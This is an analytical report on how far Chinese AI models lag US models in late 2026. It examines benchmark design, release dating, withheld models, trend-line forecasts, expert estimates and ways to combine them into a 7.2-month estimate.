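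Kimi K3 is an important counterexample. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 1,543 on AA-Briefcase, an entirely private set of office projects, second to Fable 5's 1,574. On an Elo-style scale, that gap means Fable 5 would win about 54 percent of comparisons with K3. Fable 5 was the only US model that had beaten K3, so K3's backward lag on this test was 1.2 months, no longer than on the mostly public index. Artificial Analysis also reports that K3 came first on the private AutomationBench-AA at launch. Moonshot can't have trained on the questions in these private tests unless they leaked. It could have trained on the same kinds of work, but any resulting gain in scores would reflect a real improvement at that work.

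Contamination alone therefore can't explain why K3 looked so much closer to the US on the Intelligence Index than on the ECI. Training for popular types of task may explain more of the difference.

### Narrower abilities

Chinese models may also be strong in fewer areas. K3.1 Pro's results in version 5 fit this explanation better than contamination. It came first on one public test, of command-line work, but scored about half as much as the leaders on two others, which covered science and difficult questions. If contamination had raised its scores by a similar amount on every public test, its results should have been more even.

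Factual knowledge is one possible weak area. On AA-Omniscience, Kimi K3 answered 46 percent of questions correctly, up from 33 percent for K2.6, but its rate of invented answers rose from 39 to 51 percent. K3 still gained 13 points over K2.6 on the index as a whole, so a higher total can hide a decline in one ability.

When a model is strong in only a few areas, its measured lag depends on how much weight the index gives those areas. In version 4.1, agents and coding made up 58 percent of the index, which favored K3. In version 5, coding and science each make up 25 percent. Neither set of weights is wrong, but a government worried about weapons research and a company buying a coding assistant need different weights.

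### How hard the model is allowed to work

The test setup can change a score by more than the gap between the two countries. Many models now have an effort setting that controls how long they work on a problem. On version 5, Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between its lowest and highest settings, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. At the lowest setting it would score about 35, turning a 12-point US lead over K3.1 Pro into an 11-point deficit.

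Effort settings also mattered more on the newer tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores varied by 20 points across its settings on version 4.3 and by 29 on version 5. If a comparison runs every US model at full effort, harder tests will therefore widen the gap between countries partly because US models can use more computation on each problem. Running models at full effort is a fair way to measure the most they can do, but a customer with a fixed budget may see a much smaller gap.

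The harness can have an effect too. Artificial Analysis switched its Terminal-Bench harness from Terminus 2 to the simpler mini-SWE-agent when it moved to the newer tasks, according to its September announcement. Version 4.3 also replaced a customer-service test with AutomationBench-AA. The change in K3's gap to Fable 5 therefore has several possible causes, and the total scores don't show how much each contributed.

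Scores for open-weight models have an extra source of error, because many companies host the same weights and may compress or configure the model differently. In August, Artificial Analysis launched "Same Model, Different Accuracy", an index of how accuracy varies between providers of the same model. A badly configured host would make a Chinese model look weaker and lengthen the estimated lag. Hosting errors are less likely to have affected the first results for Kimi K3, because only Moonshot was offering the model when Artificial Analysis tested it.

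### Old tests and new ones

US developers also train for tests. Meta, for example, tried private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If developers in both countries did this equally, both sets of scores would rise and the lag would change little. In explaining its move to private tests, Artificial Analysis described laboratories gaming evaluations without singling out Chinese ones. The claim that Chinese models benefit more therefore depends mainly on comparisons such as Ihle's, and K3's private results show that it doesn't hold for every model.

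The age of the tests probably matters as much as their secrecy. Of the ten tests in the Intelligence Index in January 2026, only AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Terminal-Bench remained in some version by November. HLE-Diamond makes a fourth if it counts as the successor to one of the others. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond because leading models had saturated it, scoring so close to the maximum that the test no longer separated them. It kept choosing new tests that were still difficult for the best models, which were American for most of the year.

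As a result, the gap tends to shrink when a new Chinese model comes out and grow when the tests are revised. Kimi K2.6 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 in the spring and 12 behind after the June revision. In July, Kimi K3 came within 3 points of the leader, but it was 9 behind after the September revisions, which coincided with new US models. K3.1 Pro then apparently cut the gap to 3 points, and version 5 raised it to 12.

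Chinese developers closed most of each gap within about two months, although by different means and on different tests. Scores rose after each set of tests became known, which could mean that the developers trained for the tests or that they made real progress on skills US models had acquired a few months earlier. K3's 727-point gain over K2.6 on the private AA-Briefcase test supports real progress in office work, but FrontierMath results show no sign of a similar catch-up in mathematics.

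An estimate made just before a revision will therefore tend to understate the lag on the newest abilities, while one made just after will tend to overstate the lag on work people already use AI for. Comparing estimates from before and after a revision would make the US appear to be pulling away, even if neither country had released a model in between.

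## Release dates, withheld models and the time needed to catch up

Even if the tests stay the same, the lag depends on which day counts as a model's release. A model can have several candidates.

| Date | Example |
|---|---|
| End of training | Developers rarely publish it |
| First internal use | Claude Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 |
| Limited access | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 |
| Public release | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |
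| Publication of weights | Kimi K3, planned for 27 July 2026, eleven days after its announcement |

A company can also announce a model months before anyone outside it can use the model, as OpenAI did with o3, or after people have started using it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, before Zhipu confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash.

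A later US date shortens the backward lag, and a later Chinese date lengthens it. If h_US is the time that the matching US model existed before its release, and h_CN is the same for the Chinese model, then:

capability lag = public lag + h_US − h_CN

The capability lag, unlike the public lag, counts models that exist but have not been released. Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro, the first US model at its level on the ECI. If OpenAI had used GPT-5.4 Pro internally for six weeks before release and Moonshot had used K3 for two, the capability lag would be about 5.3 months. If both companies had waited equally long, it would still be 4.4 months.

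For most models, nobody outside the companies knows the two waiting times, h_US and h_CN. scaling01 thinks American laboratories test for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add another month to the lag. That month is a guess about the difference between h_US and h_CN, so adding it to ChinaTalk's two months would count much of the same delay twice.

### Mythos Preview, counted and left out

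Only selected partners got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 9 June the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training.

Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, because Anthropic published a result only on its own version of the index. scaling01 converts that result to an ECI score of 161, with a 90 percent interval from 158 to 166. The conversion looks reasonable if Fable 5 is a closely related model. scaling01 used a score of 160 for Fable 5, and Epoch AI scored it at 161 later in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

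Counting Mythos Preview from 7 April leaves K3's backward lag unchanged. Using 24 February instead adds nine days, because Mythos Preview then replaces GPT-5.4 Pro as the first US model at K3's level. But this compares Mythos Preview's internal date with GPT-5.4 Pro's release date, and OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.4 Pro internally for some time before March.

Counting Mythos Preview has a larger effect on the US frontier itself. If it is counted, the US reached a score of about 161 on 7 April, when the model was announced, or on 24 February, when it was first used internally. If it is not, the US did not reach that score until Fable 5 in June, two to three and a half months later. However, Epoch AI's September table puts GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, within a point of Fable 5. If that difference is ignored, Mythos Preview was ahead of the public frontier by about two weeks from its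 announcement, or eight weeks from its first internal use.

Counting Mythos Preview also makes US progress look faster. Anthropic's trend line on the ECI rises by 25 points a year with it and by 18.1 without it, so over a quarter of the measured speed comes from one model that the public never used.

### Suspended and restricted models

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June shows how the gap between publicly available US and Chinese models can change without any change in the models' abilities. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Fable 5 scored 60, four points more than the next US model.

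| Comparison on version 4.1 | Fable 5 counted | Fable 5 left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to GLM-5.2, mid-June | 9 points | 5 points |
| Gap to Kimi K3, 16 July | 3 points | 2 points |
| K3's backward lag at launch | 37 days | 7 days |

Counting only the models on sale during the suspension would have reduced the gap to GLM-5.2 by almost half. GLM-5.2's backward lag was 3.4 months with or without Fable 5, because older US models had already reached 51. K3's lag did depend on Fable 5, because the only other US model above K3 was GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week before it. K3's lag can also be measured from when access to Fable 5 resumed. Arena counts Fable 5's votes from 1 July, so access had probably resumed by then, and K3's lag from that date is 15 days.

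In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters. The model's score on the index is unknown. OpenAI did release the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which later scored 55 on version 5 of the index, two points below the older GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore plausibly have raised the US record.

Restrictions distort the comparison most in hacking, where developers have the strongest reason to withhold a model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and that OpenAI limits it to approved security customers. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models did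 so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. But ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so for someone without special access, the best Chinese open-weight model may be at least as useful for hacking as anything from the US, although American developers have much stronger models.

Zhipu also delayed releasing a model's weights for this reason. It launched GLM-5.3 in August but planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested them. In Zhipu's own tests, the model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 78.0 for Claude Mythos 5. If GLM-5.3 is the record holder, the delay adds half a month to the lag of open-weight models. It doesn't add to the Chinese lag, because customers could already use the model through Zhipu's service.

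The date when a model's weights are published can matter more than that. In October, while Moonshot was withholding the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with published weights scored 14 points lower than K3.1 Pro on version 5 of the index from Artificial Analysis (2026).

More is known about unreleased American models than about unreleased Chinese ones. In July, scaling01 presumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training, and suspected that legal uncertainty about their hacking and weapons-related abilities was delaying their release. GPT-6 Astra was on the Intelligence Index by the end of September, so K3 may well have launched while stronger US models were awaiting release. scaling01 also mentions rumours of models with ten trillion parameters at several American companies, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion, but parameter count is a poor guide to ability.

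Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company Zhipu had delayed its releases because it had less access to AI chips. If Zhipu could not finish its models on time, that delay is part of the capability lag. The public lag and the capability lag differ only when a company withholds a finished model.

A shrinking gap in points is therefore weak evidence that China is catching up if US companies have just withheld or suspended their best models. A shorter backward lag is better evidence, unless the missing US model would have been the first to match the Chinese one.

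### Autumn 2026, release by release

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index changed the tests, so the releases before and after it need to be described separately. On version 4.3, Kimi K3 was 9 points behind the leader in early September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on 30 September, the same as GPT-6 Astra, so it did not raise the US record. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, and by late October the gap was 3 points.

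Version 5 gives a short series of its own:

| Date | New on the index | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Start of version 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 13 |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The second row depends on the dating rule. Google had opened Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). If only public models count, the gap was still 12 points then. The index had also ranked Argon while access was limited. But Fable 5 took first place in June, two months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview, which suggests that Artificial Analysis never scored Mythos Preview. An index can include a restricted model only if the developer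 lets the testers use it, so only some withheld models raise the US record.

Google's Carbon ranked first overall because of its scores in science, knowledge and business workflows, but it trailed K3.1 Pro on the private office projects of AA-Briefcase, 1,609 to 1,678.

Fable 5.2 had a much larger effect, raising the US record by 6 points. K3.1 Pro's score rose by 1 point over the same weeks, probably because of a new test run or rounding. The gap would be 19 points with K3.1 Pro's October score.

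Two other Chinese releases left the gap unchanged. Alibaba claimed that Qwen4-Max beat both Claude Fable 5.1 and K3.1 Pro at coding, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. But in late November Tom's Hardware still named K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model on the index, so Qwen4-Max either scored lower or had no score yet. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November and offered it through its own chat service and coding products, with access for outside software to follow. Independent testers usually need that access, so a model can be in public use for weeks before it appears on a leaderboard.

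The gap shrank by 6 points over the autumn on version 4.3 and grew by 6 on version 5. Points on the two versions aren't equivalent, but China's gain in October and its loss in November look similar in size.

Fable 5.2 did not affect K3.1 Pro's backward lag, because older US models had already passed K3.1 Pro's level. It also could not change the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, because both models are older than Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that put that gap at six to seven months, but wrongly adds that newer models like Fable 5.2 have probably widened it.

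### How long until China matches Mythos Preview

To estimate the forward lag to Mythos Preview in July 2026, scaling01 fitted a straight line, c(t) = a + b × t, to the ECI scores of Chinese record models and found the date when the line reaches the target score S:

t = (S − a) / b

If S is 161, the line reaches it on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. The forward lag is 12.4 months if counted from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview, and 8.9 months if counted from the public release of Fable 5, which is treated as equally strong.

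The 90 percent band around the line reaches 161 between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027, which gives a forward lag of 8.7 to 14.4 months. This band covers only the uncertainty in the fitted line, and scaling01 holds Mythos Preview's score fixed at 161. The interval for that score runs from 158 to 166. If Chinese scores rise by about 14 points a year, a score of 158 would bring the date forward by two and a half months, and a score of 166 would delay it by more than four. Treating the two errors as independent widens the range to roughly 7.5 to 16.5 months.

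The choice of speed is also a problem, because scaling01's lines for individual laboratories reach the target sooner than the line for the whole country. The first row below is a simple calculation that starts from K3's preliminary score of 155.5 and assumes scores keep rising as fast as the Chinese record did between January and July 2026, when it went from 148.2 to 157.3 in Epoch AI's September table.

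| Chinese trend used | Points per year | Reaches 161 | Forward lag from 7 April 2026 | 90 percent band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of January to July 2026 | 19.5 | late October 2026 | 6.6 months | not calculated |
| Moonshot's models | 13.8 | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Zhipu's models | 16.2 | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months | 6.6 to 12.5 |
| All Chinese records | not stated | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 months | 8.7 to 14.4 |

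The central forecasts in the last three rows can't all be right. The Chinese frontier is the best score of any Chinese company, so it can't reach 161 in March if Moonshot gets there in December. The country line probably runs below K3's score, so its forecast is based on K3 being unusually good and later models returning to the older trend. The laboratory lines have the opposite weakness. They probably rise too fast, because scaling01 chose the two fastest-improving companies, and companies picked for recent speed are likely to slow down. The first row is the least reliable, because it ends on the day of a strong release.

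A date between late December and early March is therefore a fair central forecast. It assumes that Chinese developers keep improving at a steady rate, whatever happens to their supply of chips or their access to US models' outputs. It also does not account for the uneven timing of releases. Chinese developers went almost two months without setting a new record between Qwen3.7-Max and K3, so the actual date could differ from the forecast by that much even if the trend line is accurate.

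### What the newer Chinese models say about the forecast

Checking the forecast requires ECI scores for K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.4 and Qwen4-Max, and none has been reported. The Intelligence Index allows a rough check. The leader on version 4.3 had at least 53 points by the end of September, so K3.1 Pro, which was 3 points behind in October, had at least 50, which is Fable 5's score on the same version.

By that measure, a Chinese model had reached Fable 5's level within 4.6 months of Fable 5's release and within 6.7 months of Mythos Preview's announcement. The second figure is two months below the low end of scaling01's range. But K3 was more than three months closer to the US frontier on the Intelligence Index than on the ECI. If the same difference applies to K3.1 Pro, its forward lag on the ECI would be about ten months, which fits the forecast.

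Company claims don't settle the matter. Alibaba's claim covers only coding. Zhipu claims that GLM-5.4, with about 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion because it runs 28 of its layers twice and so processes each input more deeply. K3, which is in that size range, was still 5.5 points short of the target. Zhipu also admits that GLM-5.4 tends to repeat long stretches of reasoning.

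Epoch AI's next scores could test the predictions from the laboratory lines. ECI scores shift between editions, so these predictions are best stated relative to Fable 5, which scaling01 placed one point below Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro should score one to two points below Fable 5 in the same table on Moonshot's line, and GLM-5.4 should score less than one point below it on Zhipu's. If both models score three or more points below Fable 5, the March date becomes more plausible than the December ones. If either scores at least one point above Fable 5, China will have caught up with Mythos Preview in less than eight months.

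A security team would still be counting the lag at that point, because it needs to know when anyone can download a model that strong. Zhipu plans to publish GLM-5.4's weights only after it finishes its safety measures.

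## Expert judgement and how to combine it with measurements

In late November 2026, the newest Chinese models still had no reported ECI scores, so anyone estimating the current lag had to use judgement in place of the missing scores. People who build, test or sell models can help because they use the models for real work, and some know about computing power and unreleased models. But they also read the same leaderboards as everyone else, and many would gain from a particular answer.

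### What people have said

In July 2026, the week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said China might be only four months behind, citing estimates he had seen. 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI總裁：美陸模型差距四個月*, a Taiwanese article relaying a Bloomberg report, covers his remarks. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that Chinese technology companies were near the frontier in some areas and behind in others, but he gave no number. Investor.bg's *Сам Алтман*, a Bulgarian article, covers that interview.

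Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in early 2025 that DeepSeek had come close to US frontier models "at least in some respects". He later predicted that China would replicate Claude Mythos's abilities within 12 months, according to gentic.news, which took the remark from social media.

At a Beijing conference in January 2026, leaders of Chinese laboratories were more pessimistic about China's prospects than many Americans. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch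 up in three to five years.

Among US officials, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, close to CAISI's measured eight.

Outside the laboratories, Håvard Tveit Ihle calculated separate lags for public and private tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, measured how long open models took to pass particular closed ones. Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, discussed Zhipu's progress in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) but did not estimate a lag in months.

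| Speaker | Date | Answer | What it describes | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Early 2025 | Close in some respects | DeepSeek against the US frontier | Was campaigning for stricter chip export controls |
| Lin, Alibaba | January 2026 | Under 20% | Chance of overtaking in three to five years | Leads a competing model series |
| Tang, Zhipu | January 2026 | Gap may be widening | China against the US | Zhipu had just raised money from investors |
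| Yao, Tencent | January 2026 | Three to five years | Time needed to catch up | Tencent builds models and needs chips |
| Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | No number | Chinese companies, by area | OpenAI was raising money |
| Amodei, Anthropic | 2026 | Within 12 months | Time needed to match Mythos | Wants export controls |
| Ihle, Norwegian Defence Research Establishment | By mid-June 2026 | 4 to 6 months; 8 to 10 months | Public tests; private tests | No model to sell |
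| Brockman, OpenAI | July 2026 | Perhaps 4 months | Model development | OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Cloutier and colleagues, SemiAnalysis | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months | Time open models took to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Sells research |

Knowing an expert's interests doesn't always show which way their estimate is likely to be wrong. Amodei argued in 2025 that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important, while Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that America has a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid squandering its advantage. Both a short lag and a long one can therefore support the same policy. Tang's warning is more informative, because a company that has just sold shares has little to gain from telling investors that it may be falling behind.

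### Knowledge that scores leave out

Cloutier and colleagues combined four tests of coding, web research and office work into one score. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which would make K3's backward lag at launch about a week at most. But SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's software around the model, such as its coding tool Claude Code, and largely to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones that developers can train for.

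If the staff are right that Fable 5 is the better model, K3 was at least 37 days behind at launch. The gap could be longer, because an older US model may also have been as good as K3. A blind test in which the staff use both models in the same program could show how much of their preference is due to the software.

Users' experience can also favour Chinese models. Lambert regularly heard from AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple. But people may choose a fast model even when a slower one can do harder things, so this is better evidence of GLM-5.2's usefulness than of its lag.

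Experts also have some knowledge of how long labs take to release a model after training it. Lambert thinks Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing training, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He thinks this difference is probably the main reason Chinese models keep up with the public frontier. Cloutier and colleagues reply that the delay is not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable 5 only 114 days later.

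These two arguments are compatible. Release delays can make the public lag shorter than the lag in capability every year without explaining why the public lag has fallen. GPT-4 was released about seven months after its training ended, and DeepSeek-V2 caught up with it on the ECI almost 14 months later, so China took about 21 months from the end of GPT-4's training. If Fable 5's delay of under four months is typical today, US companies release models sooner after training than they did in 2023, and the lag in capability has fallen by more than the public lag. But one model from each period is weak evidence for that.

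Expert knowledge of chips and training methods matters more for the forward lag. At the January conference, Chinese executives said that US computing infrastructure was one to two orders of magnitude larger than China's. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware also compared Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip, at 2 petaflops in a low-precision format, with Nvidia's Rubin R200, at 50 petaflops for running models. Such a difference could slow the next Chinese model, but it doesn't affect how long ago US models reached the current one's abilities.

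People disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation, so their forecasts differ. Tom's Hardware suggests that better defences against it could lengthen the lag from 3–6 months to about 9. Lambert doubts that distillation is the main cause of China's progress. He points out that Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it by extending the later stages of training. According to Zhipu, this meant more practice environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. A company can't get the infrastructure for that kind of training by copying another model's answers. If Lambert is right, blocking distillation will lengthen the lag by less than Tom's Hardware suggests.

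He also expects GLM-5.3 to have a narrower range of abilities than Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve many kinds of customer, while a company that is still building its customer base can concentrate on the most valuable uses. For example, GLM's main models could not process images. The lag in general ability should therefore be somewhat longer than the lag estimated from coding tests.

### Where expert estimates go wrong

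Brockman's four-month figure added no new evidence, because he was passing on other people's estimates. One of those may have been Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in early 2026, which was also four months. Anyone who counts both as separate support for a four-month lag may be counting the same measurement twice.

The 3 percent gap reported in October spread in a similar way. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* and The Business Times covered the same Bloomberg Intelligence report, which relied on LiveBench scores. China Daily's figure of around 3 percent probably came from there too, so all three articles may reflect a single analyst's reading of one leaderboard.

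New releases also sway people's estimates. On 22 July 2026, Chow wrote that the US lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. By 27 November, Tom's Hardware warned of a lag of up to nine months. These can't both be right on the same scale, because the backward lag grows by at most one month per month. Only 4.2 months had passed, so a lag of three weeks in July could have grown to at most about five months by late November.

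This limit is a useful check on any pair of dated estimates. For example, the four-month lag Brockman estimated in July could have grown to a little over eight months by late November, so his estimate is compatible with a seven-month lag then. If a later estimate exceeds the limit, at least one of the two was wrong or they were based on different measures.

Many apparent disagreements come from people answering different questions. Yao's three to five years is an estimate of when China would catch up with a US frontier that keeps moving. It can be consistent with Brockman's four months, because a country can stay four months behind for five years. Amodei's 12 months is a forward lag to a single US model. Lin gave a probability of overtaking, which can't be converted into a lag without further assumptions.

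Other people judge the gap by a country's resources instead of its models, but an expert may be right about the resources and still have no good estimate of how far the models are behind. Qian describes how Americans point to China's electricity, data or talent as signs that it is winning. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of the electricity China uses, and spare power helps little without advanced chips. Prominent researchers have moved back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

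### How earlier forecasts turned out

In late 2022, some experts thought American technology was three years or more ahead, according to Chow. China took 14 months to surpass GPT-4, so that estimate was too long for language models. It may have been more accurate for chips, since the experts made it around the time of the first US export controls on advanced chips. The phrase "American technology" is too vague to show whether they meant models or chips.

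In January 2026, Tang warned that the gap might be widening. The average lag on the ECI from January to mid-August was similar to or slightly shorter than before, but Arena's text ratings showed China falling further behind over the year.

The deadline for Amodei's prediction about Mythos is probably no earlier than spring 2027. By late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already reached the score of Fable 5, a model closely related to Mythos, on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. But in Zhipu's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was still well behind Claude Mythos 5. The prediction looks likely to succeed if judged by general test scores, but it could still fail if judged by hacking ability.

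Lin's and Yao's forecasts cover periods ending between 2029 and 2031. A Chinese lead by then would not prove Lin wrong, because he gave it a probability of just under 20 percent. Judging his accuracy would take many forecasts of the same kind.

Cloutier and colleagues make a claim that can be checked sooner. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and find that open models caught up with each era's first leading closed model in half the time it took in the era before. In the reasoning era, a new version of DeepSeek-R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

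The halving depends partly on which closed model the time is measured from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured from GPT-5.2, the time fell by about 30 percent instead of almost half. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because most experts see it as the start of the era, which is itself a judgement. Even measured from Opus 4.5, three eras provide only two changes between eras, too few to establish a law. If the halving continued, open models would catch the first leader of the next era in about two and a half months.

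### A better way to ask

Most of these statements came from interviews, essays and conferences, where each person chose what to answer. A short written survey can produce more comparable estimates.

1. Fix the definition. For example: "On 31 March 2027, how many months earlier did a publicly available US model first reach the ECI score of the best publicly available Chinese model?" Specify which edition of the index will settle the question, and whether small differences in score count as ties.

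2. Ask for a range and reasons. Each expert gives a low value with a 10 percent chance that the lag is shorter, a middle value with even chances on both sides, and a high value with a 10 percent chance that the lag is longer. They should answer before seeing anyone else's numbers.

3. Ask where each number comes from. An expert who has tested the models on private tasks has independent evidence. Five people who have read the same Epoch AI chart have one piece of evidence between them, so the organiser should count that chart once.

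4. Take the median of the middle values. If the answers are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 36 months, the mean is 12.2 but the median is 7. The fifth person may have been answering Yao's question instead of Brockman's, and the organiser should check before discarding the answer.

5. Score the forecasts when the date arrives, and keep the scores for the next survey.

A standard way to do the scoring is to penalise each of the three values separately. If an expert gives x as the value with probability q of being too high, and the outcome is y, the penalty is:

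- q × (y − x) if the outcome is above x
- (1 − q) × (x − y) if the outcome is below x

Suppose expert A answers 4, 7 and 10 months, while expert B answers 6, 7 and 8. If the lag is 7 months, A's penalties add up to 0.6 and B's to only 0.2, because B was more precise. If the lag is 9 months, A's total is 1.6 and B's is 2.2. Experts therefore benefit from giving a narrow range only when they have good grounds for it.

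### When experts share their errors

Asking more people helps much less if they all make the same mistake. Suppose each expert's estimate has a typical error of σ months, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. Then the variance of the average of n estimates is:

Var = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If five experts each have a typical error of 2 months and their errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is 4/5, and its standard error is the square root of that, or 0.9 months. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.7, the variance is 4 × (1 + 4 × 0.7)/5 = 3.04 and the standard error is 1.7 months, which is what about 1.3 independent experts would give.

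| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 months | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.7, going from five experts to a hundred hardly reduces the error of the combined estimate. Adding one person who has run different tests would help more. The 0.7 is an assumption, but a high correlation is plausible when most experts start from the same few leaderboards. If those leaderboards all make Chinese models look too strong, the experts who rely on them will all underestimate the lag.

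Shared errors also make a panel look more certain than it is, because they move all the answers in the same direction and so don't add to the spread. The expected spread is only σ√(1 − ρ), or 1.1 months when σ is 2 months and ρ is 0.7. An organiser who took that spread for each expert's typical error, and treated the five answers as independent, would calculate a standard error of 0.5 months, less than a third of the true one.

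Taking the median of the experts' estimates limits the effect of one strange answer, but an error that all the experts share moves the median as much as the mean.

### An estimate for 27 November 2026

The goal is to estimate the general backward lag on 27 November 2026, counting only models that were open to the public. Many published figures measure something else or rely on the same evidence as another figure.

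| Figure | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|
| CAISI: eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Newer Chinese models have since overtaken V4 Pro |
| Epoch AI: seven months | An average since 2023, not a current lag |
| Arena text ratings: 9.7 months for Kimi K3 | No text rating reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| AISI: four to seven months | Covers only hacking |
| Mozilla: 4.4 months | Covers open-weight models and task length |
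| Brockman: four months | Repeats other estimates |
| 80,000 Hours: six and a half months | May repeat Epoch AI's estimates |
| Chow: weeks | A reaction to new releases, before the autumn's US models |
| Mint: 3 percent | A difference in scores, with no dates to convert it |
| Sacks: six to nine months | A broad range from a policy debate |
| Tom's Hardware: nine months | A projection of what may happen if distillation gets harder |
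| ChinaTalk: two extra months | Corrects for unreleased models |
| Amodei and Yao | Forecasts of the time needed to catch up |

Of the people quoted above, only Ihle gives a current estimate of the general lag backed by its own evidence. His estimate can be combined with two measurements, both of which need updating.

On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored at least 50 points, the same as Fable 5. The first US model at its level was therefore Fable 5, released on 9 June, or a later model. Fable 5 was 171 days old on 27 November, so the lag was at most 5.6 months.

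The ECI estimate needs a projected score for K3.1 Pro, which should be one to two points below Fable 5's on Moonshot's trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scores within a point of Fable 5, so it is probably the first public US model at that level. It was 218 days old, which gives a lag of 7.2 months. Epoch AI also put the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. That is close to 7.2 months, but it shouldn't count as another estimate because it comes from the same institute and probably the same index.

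Ihle estimates a lag of eight to ten months on private tests (midpoint 9). His analysis predates GLM-5.2, so using it for November assumes that the usual lag on such tests hasn't changed. K3's good results on private office tasks suggest that the lag may have fallen, but K3.1 Pro fell much further behind the leader when the Intelligence Index moved to harder tests.

The three inputs are therefore 5.6, 7.2 and 9.0 months, and their median is 7.2. The first could be lower without changing the median.

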